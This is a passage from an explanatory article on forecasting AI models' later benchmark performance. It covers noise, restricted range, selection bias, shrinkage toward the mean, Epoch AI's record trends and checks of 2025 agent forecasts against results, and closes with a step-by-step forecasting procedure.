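A forecaster who uses this slope moves each score towards 65%. For new models similar to the old ones, this reduces the typical error from about 7 points to about 5. But a model that would score 90% on the full benchmark also averages 90% on random sets of 50 questions, and its average forecast is

65 + 0.58 × (90 − 65) = 80%

which is 10 points too low. The plain average has no such bias, and its error for this model has an SD of about 4 points. Moving a noisy score towards the mean helps only if it is the mean of the right group.

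One method did better than the plain average in both situations. It uses the old models' results to predict how the new model will do on each question, including the 50 it has already answered. It then adjusts the plain average by the difference between the average prediction for the unanswered questions and the average prediction for the answered ones. If the predictions are all too low by the same amount, the error cancels. The gains were modest and shrank as the new models outperformed the old ones by more. For a model better than any seen before, asking more questions is safer than relying on a relation learned from weaker models.

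### Disagreement that equal training removes

Strong models may also rank differently on two tests because their developers prepared them differently. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested this with 61 models from six families, the largest with 14 billion parameters, on 24 benchmarks. They tested the models as released, then fine-tuned each model separately on each benchmark's training examples and tested it again. They used the same fine-tuning procedure throughout, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models.

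| Agreement between benchmarks (Kendall's tau) | As released | After equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all pairs | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| The two mathematics tests | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| NQ-Open, a question-answering test, with the others | 0.23 | 0.74 |

Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Average decision accuracy, the share of model comparisons on which two benchmarks agree, rose from about 76% to about 88%. Both measurements covered the same models, which ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, so the original disagreement did not come from a narrow selection of models. Much of it apparently arose because some models had seen more material like a given test during training.

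Fine-tuning could also have raised agreement by widening the spread of scores or by reducing noise, for example if some models had failed to use the expected answer format. The average tau cannot separate these effects from the effect of preparation. The choice of benchmarks may also have raised agreement, because Zhang and colleagues excluded six that gave odd results during fine-tuning, such as no improvement in more than a fifth of the models. No one has run the same experiment on closed frontier models, whose developers often don't allow this kind of fine-tuning.

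The experiment tested early scores directly by comparing how well models predicted newly written text before they were trained to follow instructions with their benchmark performance after fine-tuning. The rankings agreed with a tau of 0.78. For instruction-trained models, tau was only 0.51, probably because instruction training improves benchmark results while making models worse at predicting ordinary text. An early score can therefore work well at one stage of development and badly at the next, even if the range is wide at both.

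Whether differences in preparation matter depends on how the model will be used. A company that will fine-tune a model for its own work should care more about the ranking after equal training, but one that will use the model as released should care about the unequal preparation, because it affects the results the company will get.

### Ceilings and missing hard tasks

A test that is too easy hides differences between strong models, just as one that is too hard hides differences between models that score near chance. Two models that solve 95% and 97% of HumanEval's 164 problems differ by only about three problems, and few hard problems remain on which the better model could show a larger lead.

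*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when it can no longer reliably distinguish the top models and their scores are close to the highest attainable. If the top models are indistinguishable but still have room to improve, the paper calls the benchmark stagnant. This difference matters to a forecaster because new models' scores may spread out again on a stagnant benchmark but have little room to do so on a saturated one.

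Akhtar and colleagues compared the top five models on each of 60 benchmarks and found high or very high saturation on 29. Their index is based on the gap between the first and fifth models, so it does not distinguish saturation from stagnation. They also calculate it as if a test of n questions had only √n, so that the size of the test does not dominate the result. Suppose the top model scores 90% on 10,000 questions and the fifth scores 88%. The standard error of that difference is about 0.44 points if the errors are unrelated, so the gap is real. Counting the test as 100 questions raises the standard error to 4.4 points and gives a saturation index of 0.82, in the "high" range. The adjustment may be reasonable as a rough allowance for other sources of noise, but 29 probably overstates how many benchmarks cannot separate their top five models.

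A ceiling on individual tasks can also make models seem to be growing more alike. Sha and Zhao found that the effective dimensionality of SWE-bench Verified fell by 28% as the average success rate of the systems tested rose from 25% to 66%. The decline disappeared when they used only the 70 tasks on which the variation between systems had stayed about the same, so at least part of it came from tasks that had become too easy to separate the systems.

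Even a test without a ceiling effect may have too few hard tasks to measure strong models. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of METR's time horizons on a discussion forum, points out that leading models in 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, a range covered by only 14 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got an estimated horizon of 59 minutes even though it completed about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours. Its failures on all six tasks lasting two to four hours, mostly cybersecurity exercises, pulled the fitted curve down. A model with a 30% chance of completing each of those tasks would fail all six about 12% of the time.

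Later results were just as uncertain. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR has since moved to a new set of tasks, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with those too. To fix this, METR needs more long tasks, and testing more models would not help. The tasks also need to cover more varied subjects, because otherwise a developer that happens to train for cybersecurity could gain a much longer measured horizon from a few extra successes.

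The discussion of the critique also contains an example of range restriction across tasks instead of models. METR had plotted models' average success rate against task length, which accounted for 83% of the variation. One commenter repeated the analysis without the shortest tasks, which take people between a second and a minute, and the figure fell to 51%. The slope hardly changed. Success fell by 7.2 percentage points for each doubling of task length with the short tasks, and by 7.6 points without them. One of the people who built the task set replied that the drop to 51% was a natural consequence of the shorter range. The commenter's analysis is informal, but the almost constant slope supports that explanation.

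### Attributing the loss to range, noise or skill

Suppose that early scores have an SD of 12 points over all models and a correlation of 0.80 with later outcomes, and that repeated tests of the same model have an SD of 2 points. Among this year's models, early scores have an SD of only 4 points. If the test had no noise, the correlation would be 0.81 over all models, and the narrower range would reduce it to 0.38 among this year's. Noise lowers that to 0.33, so the narrower range accounts for nearly all of the expected loss.

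A correlation of 0.33 among this year's models would match the expected value and need no further explanation. If the correlation is 0.05, the analyst should check whether chance could explain the gap before considering differences in skill. With 40 models, the 95% interval runs from −0.27 to 0.36, which includes 0.33, so chance could explain it. With 100 models, the interval runs from −0.15 to 0.24, which excludes 0.33, so the analyst should look for another cause.

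| Cause of the lower correlation | What identifies it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow range | The slope stays about the same | METR's tasks without the shortest ones |
| Noise | Repeating or lengthening the test changes the order of the models | 50 questions for models 2 points apart |
| Ceiling | Harder tasks separate the models again | HumanEval scores of 95% and 97% |
| Scoring rule | Rescoring the same results changes the agreement | GSO and SWE-fficiency |
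| Unequal preparation | Agreement rises after equal training | The 61 fine-tuned models |
| Different skills | The correlation stays low in a large group with a wide range and little noise, even after equal training | Possibly MATH and MuSR in the subset of 188 |

Models adjacent in rank show lower agreement mostly because their scores span a narrow range, so noise decides the order of those that are nearly tied. Narrow range probably also explains much of the disagreement about models released close together. Range and noise are unlikely to explain the negative correlation between MATH and MuSR, or the disagreement that *Train-before-Test* found across a wide range of models. In those cases, a forecaster predicting which model will do better at a particular job needs a test that resembles the job, not a longer test or a wider sample. The forecaster also needs to run that test on the models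 in the form in which someone will use them.

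## Forecasting the later performance of a strong model

Selection can bias a forecast based on a strong model's score, even on a suitable test. The bias can come from how the models used to fit the forecasting rule were chosen, or from why this model was chosen.

### Fitting the line to selected models

Suppose the forecaster in the running example fits a straight line to a selected tenth of the candidates, then uses it to forecast the later performance of a new candidate when only its early score is known. The first row of the table gives the right forecasts.

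| Line fitted to | Forecast for an early score of 0 | Forecast for an early score of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 0 | 1.20 |
| Top 10% by early score | 0 | 1.20 |
| Top 10% by later outcome | 1.60 | 1.89 |
| Top 10% by the sum of both | 1.87 | 1.49 |
| Top 10% by a third measure | 0.83 | 1.48 |

If candidates are selected on the early score alone and later performance is linearly related to that score, the forecast stays unbiased, but it ranks the strong candidates poorly. Predicting the group's average outcome for every strong candidate would give errors with an SD of 0.84. Using each candidate's early score reduces the SD only to 0.80 and puts about 59% of pairs in the right order.

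An unbiased line can also be very imprecise. With 15 models from the top tenth, the standard error of the slope is about 0.5, so a fitted slope of 0.1 or 1.1 would not be unusual. With 15 unselected models, the standard error would be about 0.2. The forecast for an early score of 0 is also a long extrapolation, because every selected model scored above 1.28.

A line fitted only to models known to have succeeded is too flat and predicts later scores that are too high, especially for models with low early scores. The line is correct for models that later succeed, but at the time of the forecast nobody knows whether the new model will be one of them.

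Selection on a third measure is easier to handle, because the forecaster may know whether the new model was selected. Suppose a developer releases only models that pass an internal review. A line fitted to released models is about right for the next released model but too high for one that the developer has not reviewed. The full-population rule, 0.6 × X, is too low for models that passed. In the running example, their forecasts would average 0.74 and their outcomes 1.23, because the review detected qualities that the early score missed.

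The forecaster should therefore fit the line to models that passed the same filters as the new one, counting only filters whose results are known at the time of the forecast.

### Correcting the score of the best of several models

A model that scores highest of many has usually had good luck as well as high ability. If the developer tests it again, its score will on average be closer to the group's mean, which is called regression toward the mean. The shrinkage formula estimates how much of its lead is real:

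estimated true score = group mean + reliability × (observed score − group mean)

Suppose a developer tests 25 candidates whose true scores have an SD of 1 point, with noise that also has an SD of 1 point. The observed scores have an SD of √(1² + 1²) = 1.41 points, and their reliability is 1/2. The highest of 25 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.97 SDs above the mean, so the winner leads the average by

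1.97 × 1.41 = 2.8 points

Half of the winner's 2.8-point lead is real. If the developer tests the model on new questions and its lead falls to 1.4 points, the model has not got worse.

The runner-up leads the average by about 2.2 points, of which 1.1 are real. The winner's expected true advantage over the runner-up is therefore only 0.3 points, and the winner is the better model about 62% of the time. Testing 100 candidates instead of 25 would find a better winner but exaggerate its score more. That winner would lead the average by 3.5 points, of which about 1.8 would be real.

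A rule fitted to observed scores already includes this correction, so shrinking the early score first would apply it twice. In the running example, shrinking a score of 2 before applying the slope of 0.6 would give a forecast of 0.96 instead of 1.2. Applying the slope for true ability (0.75) to the unshrunk score would leave the correction out and give 1.5.

A forecast needs an extra correction when the new score contains more luck than the scores used to fit the rule, as when a developer publishes the best of many attempts but the rule comes from models entered once. The two identical copies that Singh and colleagues submitted to Chatbot Arena differed by 17 rating points, which suggests noise with an SD of about 12. With that much noise, the highest-scoring of 27 identical copies would appear about 24 points better than it was. An SD estimated from two copies is unreliable, however, and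 Meta's 27 versions presumably differed in quality, so part of the best version's lead was probably real.

The right mean to shrink toward is the mean of the candidates from which the model was selected. If the 25 candidates average 70%, the winner scores about 72.8% and its estimated true score is 71.4%. If the forecaster instead used all public models, with a mean of 50% and a true SD of 15 points, the reliability would be above 0.99 and the formula would give 72.7%, correcting for almost none of the winner's luck. Combining the wide group's mean with the narrow group's reliability would be even less accurate, giving 61.4%.

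More generally, the forecaster should use the narrowest group with a known mean and spread that the model belonged to before anyone saw its score. Models of similar size and training may form such a group. Older, weaker models do not, and in an earlier example, shrinking the 90% model's score toward their mean made the forecast 10 points too low.

### Trends through record-setting models

Forecasts of frontier capability often use only models that had the highest published score when they were released. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale.

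Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a steepness:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−steepness × (capability − difficulty)))

The curve predicts a score of 50% when a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Fitting it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks made it possible to compare models that had never been tested on the same benchmark.

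According to Epoch AI, the record on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Thirteen models have set records in that time, from OpenAI's o1-mini at 136.6 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 162.5 in June 2026. Each record beat the previous one by an average of 2.2 points, while the 90% intervals for the individual scores are 4.7 points wide on average. Only the first gain, 6 points from o1-mini to o1, is large enough that the two models' intervals do not overlap.

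Overlapping intervals do not prove that a step from one model to the next was due to chance, because models share many benchmarks and therefore some of the error. But the upward trend is much better established than the order of neighbouring models. The total rise of 26 points is far larger than any interval, and leaving out o1-mini lowers the fitted slope only from 14.2 to 13.9 points a year.

Luck helps a model set a record, so record scores probably overstate the models' true capability a little. This does not matter for a forecast of the next record, because luck will probably help set that one too. A forecaster interested in the true capability of the model that sets it should shrink the model's score. If developers start releasing more models, luck will also raise the highest score by more, and the trend in records will steepen slightly even if the models improve no faster.

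The trend in record scores is a poor guide to models that don't set records. Epoch AI lists 17 models released between 8 July and 13 August 2026. They average 155, almost 9 points below the trend, and none reached it. Fifteen also fell below Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval, which is for the next record, not the next release. Many of the 17 were small or cheap models that nobody would have expected to set a record.

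Even a developer's strongest line of models can stay below the trend. Anthropic released seven Claude Opus models between May 2025 and July 2026, and each was 2 to 6 points below the trend on release. Scores rose by 18.6 points from the first model to the last. A forecast for the next Opus model should start from these seven results.

Even when the question is about records, the prediction interval can include impossible scores. Epoch AI refitted the trend to 500 resampled versions of the index and added the scatter of records around the line. For 9 July 2026, this gave an interval from 160.0 to 168.3. But a new record had to exceed 162.5, so any score in the interval up to 162.5 was impossible. A forecaster should cut off that part and spread its probability over the rest.

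### Failed runs and unreleased models

A line through published models leaves out training runs that failed. Suppose 100 runs had the same early score. Eighty finished, and their models average 60% on a later test. The developers abandoned the other 20, whose last checkpoints would have averaged 30%. A forecast of 60% is right for a finished model but too high for a run that has just started:

0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 30% = 54%

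Usually nobody has tested the abandoned checkpoints. If their average could be anything from 0% to 60%, the average over all runs is between 48% and 60%. The forecaster can also give an 80% chance that the run produces a model and an expected score of 60% if it does, which is more useful to someone whose plans depend on having the model at all.

Unreleased models can bias a forecast in either direction. If developers withhold disappointing models, the published ones look better than the average model developers train. If developers withhold their most capable models because of cost or risk, the best published model is weaker than the best one that exists. That gap affects forecasts of what developers use internally, but not forecasts of the best public model.

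Models can also disappear after publication. Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena had removed 205 of 243 public models without telling their developers, although its official list of removed models had only 47 names. Of the 205, 64% were open-weight or fully open-source. Ratings followed over time will therefore be less complete for open models than for proprietary ones.

*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) describes the decision to publish as a collider, a variable that two others influence. Selecting data based on a collider can create an association between those two variables, as in Berkson's paradox. The paper's example is private testing on Chatbot Arena, where some companies could publish only their best score, which makes their training methods look better than they are.

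They examine the cheaper substitutes that researchers use when they cannot train large models repeatedly, and ask what each one has to assume.

| Substitute | Main threat |
|---|---|
| Experiments on small models | The result may not hold for large models or other training recipes |
| A cheaper change to the model, or a cheaper measure of the result | The experiment may answer a different question |
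| Comparisons of published models | Unrecorded differences or selection may explain the result |
| Comparisons within one training run | One part of the training may affect another |

König and colleagues stress that published data alone cannot show whether an unrecorded difference between models explains the models' results. Calendar time is a common problem because newer models differ from older ones in design and in how closely their training text resembles the benchmarks. Showing that results from small models hold at a larger scale also requires training some larger ones. The paper cites successes, such as an accurate forecast for a 67-billion-parameter model from runs that used a thousandth of the computation, and failures after changes to the training text. It does not estimate how large the biases usually are.

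Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, gives an idea of how large the selection bias could be. Whitfill criticizes a 2024 paper, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which estimated how fast training methods improve by relating published models' loss to model size, the amount of training text and the release date. Whitfill objects that developers choose the amount of text after seeing how well their methods work, perhaps in small experiments.

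If developers with better methods also use more text, the analysis underestimates progress in methods because it attributes some of their effect to the text. It overestimates progress if those developers use less text because they can already beat their competitors. Whitfill simulated true progress of 45% a year. The estimate was 16.5% when the correlation between the quality of methods and the logarithm of the amount of text was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These estimates depend on how much methods differ between developers, which Whitfill had to assume.

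Whitfill also compares the published-model estimate with controlled experiments, in which a tenfold increase in text removes about 57% of the part of the loss that more text can reduce. The published-model estimate implies only about 9%. Selection is one possible reason, but the 2024 paper attributed the difference to the size of the models it covered.

The figure a forecaster should use depends on the question. A trend through published models can still forecast the next published model if developers keep choosing the amount of text as they have in the past. But a developer deciding whether to train an existing recipe on ten times as much text needs the experimental figure, because adding text while keeping the same recipe would break the past connection between the amount of text and the methods used.

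### Agent forecasts from February 2025

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) predicted how well agents, language models that use software tools for multi-step tasks, would do on three tests by January 2026. These forecasts can now be compared with results.

They used a straight line to predict the best model's Chatbot Arena rating from its release date, then an S-shaped curve to predict its benchmark score from that rating. They fitted the line only to models with a higher rating than every earlier model, which suited a forecast of the frontier. They fitted the curve to all available models, assuming that a frontier model would get the same benchmark score as any other model with the same rating.

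Pimpale and colleagues backtested six methods on 38 models and six benchmarks by fitting each method to earlier models and using it to predict later ones. For frontier models, the typical error was 9.5 percentage points with the method described above and 12.5 points when they predicted scores directly from the release date. A method that replaced the ratings with a general capability score computed from the benchmarks had a slightly lower error of 8.2 points, but they chose the ratings because almost all frontier models had them. Some of the backtests covered only two months, while the real forecasts were for 11 months ahead.

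The paper makes separate forecasts for different levels of elicitation, the effort put into getting the best performance from a model through better tools, instructions and repeated attempts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified with the paper's simple set-up, but 62.2% with the best public one.

The AI Digest surveyed 421 people, who forecast results on the same three benchmarks. Epoch AI reviewed the survey and reported the best results at the end of 2025. Cybench consists of tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions. RE-Bench consists of open-ended machine learning problems, with a score of 1 for human experts.

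| Benchmark | Forecast, simple set-up | Forecast, best set-up | Survey median | Best result, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The forecasts for the best set-up were 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. The forecasts for the simple set-up can't be scored fairly against these results because developers had improved the set-ups as well as the models. The same problem applies to RE-Bench, where the 1.13 result covers only five of the seven tasks. Pimpale and colleagues had expected agents to match experts on RE-Bench around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Agents did so about a year early, which was within the interval, but the interval was too wide to be much use for planning.

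Three benchmarks are too few to show a general bias, and the errors went in both directions. The survey's medians for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench were close to the statistical forecasts, so the volunteers made nearly the same errors. This suggests that the errors came more from the benchmarks and from what developers did in 2025 than from the statistical method.

Weak elicitation is a plausible cause of the forecast error on Cybench. Pimpale and colleagues observed that their two forecasts were only 11 points apart, probably because few people had tried to get the best out of models on that test. The statistical forecast was therefore based on little information about how much scores could rise with better set-ups. Epoch AI attributes the survey's error partly to a belief that developers would be reluctant to report high scores on cyberattacks, but that cannot explain the statistical forecast's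 error.

The S-shaped curve for SWE-bench Verified levelled off at 100%, so it did not allow for faulty or unsolvable tasks. Epoch AI doubted that faulty tasks explained why scores stopped near 80%, because it estimated that 5% to 10% of tasks were faulty and the models it had tested had collectively solved 87%. If 15% or more of the tasks were faulty, they could account for most of the gap between the forecast and the actual scores.

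Inflated ratings could also make such forecasts too high. Singh and colleagues found that raising the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training mixture from 0% to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Developers can therefore improve a model's rating without necessarily making it better at software engineering. Only one of the three forecasts was too high, so inflation cannot be the main explanation for the errors.

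Another weakness is that the curve is fitted to all developers' models. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its general capability implied, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. The curve averages over such differences, so it can mispredict the record-setting model even if it is right for the typical one.

### Forecasting benchmark scores from smaller models

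A developer can forecast a strong model's performance without using ratings or release dates by fitting a scaling law to its own smaller models. In 2025 and 2026, researchers reached different conclusions about how well this works for benchmark scores.

Lourie, Hu and Cho's *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reported the finding, mentioned earlier, that most scaling laws for benchmark scores are unreliable, even when the training text and the text used to measure loss stay the same. Some scores jump suddenly, some fall as models improve, and some follow no trend. A relation found in one experiment can disappear when the data or the task changes. The paper reuses models from earlier projects, including *DataDecide*, so it shares any bias in them. It limits its conclusion to current methods.

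Krajewski and colleagues' *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reaches a more favourable conclusion. They found that accuracy on several popular benchmarks followed a predictable curve when related directly to training computation, and the curve could also account for different amounts of training text per parameter. Most earlier methods instead predicted loss or another intermediate measure first, then used that to predict accuracy.

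These results conflict less than they seem to. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes Krajewski and colleagues' result as applying to controlled conditions. It also cites evidence that models trained with similar amounts of computation can differ widely because of later training, which teaches them to use abilities they already have. A developer who keeps the training recipe fixed can therefore expect more accurate forecasts than an outsider who compares several developers' models.

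*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network on public checkpoints to predict a model's future accuracy from its accuracy so far and its loss on individual pieces of text. The method does not assume that scores follow a particular curve. Over 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for S-shaped scaling laws, and it also worked on model families outside its training data. However, an average can hide large errors on the few tasks where scores change abruptly, and the public checkpoints probably include few failed runs. The method therefore looks promising for forecasting the rest of a normal run, but it has not been shown to detect a run that will go wrong.

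### Separating selection bias from other causes

A forecast can fail for reasons unrelated to how the models were selected. The clearest case is the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI finds that the record among non-reasoning models rose by only 6 points a year. Extending that trend to June 2026 gives about 144, almost 19 points below the actual record. Selection cannot explain the gap, because both trends use only models that set records when they came out.

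Ho and colleagues fitted a trend to data up to September 2024, just before the first reasoning models, and found that it slightly underestimated capabilities over the following year. Their method for detecting accelerations also gave false alarms in an average of 38% of simulations that contained no acceleration. A few records above the trend are therefore weak evidence that training methods have changed, unless there is also direct evidence of a new training method.

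| Cause of the error | Typical pattern | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Line fitted to successes | New models do worse than forecast, especially weak starters | Add failed and unpublished models, then refit |
| Luck in the winning score | The top model falls back toward its group | Test it again on new questions |
| New training methods | Many developers' models depart from the trend after a certain date | Compare models trained with and without the new method |
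| Weak elicitation | The same model does much better with another set-up | Run older models with the new set-up |
| Flawed benchmark | All developers' scores stop at a similar level below 100% | Inspect the tasks that every model fails |

Several of these can operate at once. A new training method may also make a model better at using tools, which changes how much a better set-up helps. Running the old and new models with both the old and new set-ups would separate the effect of the model from the effect of the set-up. Without the old models' results on the new set-up, an analyst could mistake better software for a more capable model.

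### A forecasting procedure

1. Define the outcome. "The highest published score on 1 January" and "the score of this developer's next model" need different data. Specify the version of the test and the set-up as well.
2. List the filters that the model has already passed, and collect earlier models that had passed the same ones at the same stage. Include those that later failed or stayed unreleased, or work out how much they could change the result.
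3. Plot the later outcomes against the early scores. Fit a line only over the range where it matches the data, and exclude scores near chance or near the ceiling.
4. Check whether the model's score is the best of several. If so, shrink it toward the mean of the candidates it beat, unless the line comes from scores chosen in the same way. Where possible, test the model again on new questions.
5. Compare the forecast with simple alternatives, such as the group's average outcome or the last model's score plus the usual improvement. If the early score does not reduce the error, leave it out.
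6. Backtest the method. Fit it to models released before a certain date and forecast later ones, looking as far ahead as the real forecast does.
7. Give a range based on the errors in the backtest. In the running example, a model with an early score of 2 has a forecast of 1.2 and a 90% range from −0.1 to 2.5. Add a separate forecast for what would happen if training methods or elicitation changed, since past errors may not include such a change.
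8. Write down the forecast and its assumptions before the result is known. When it arrives, check the causes in the table above before changing the method.
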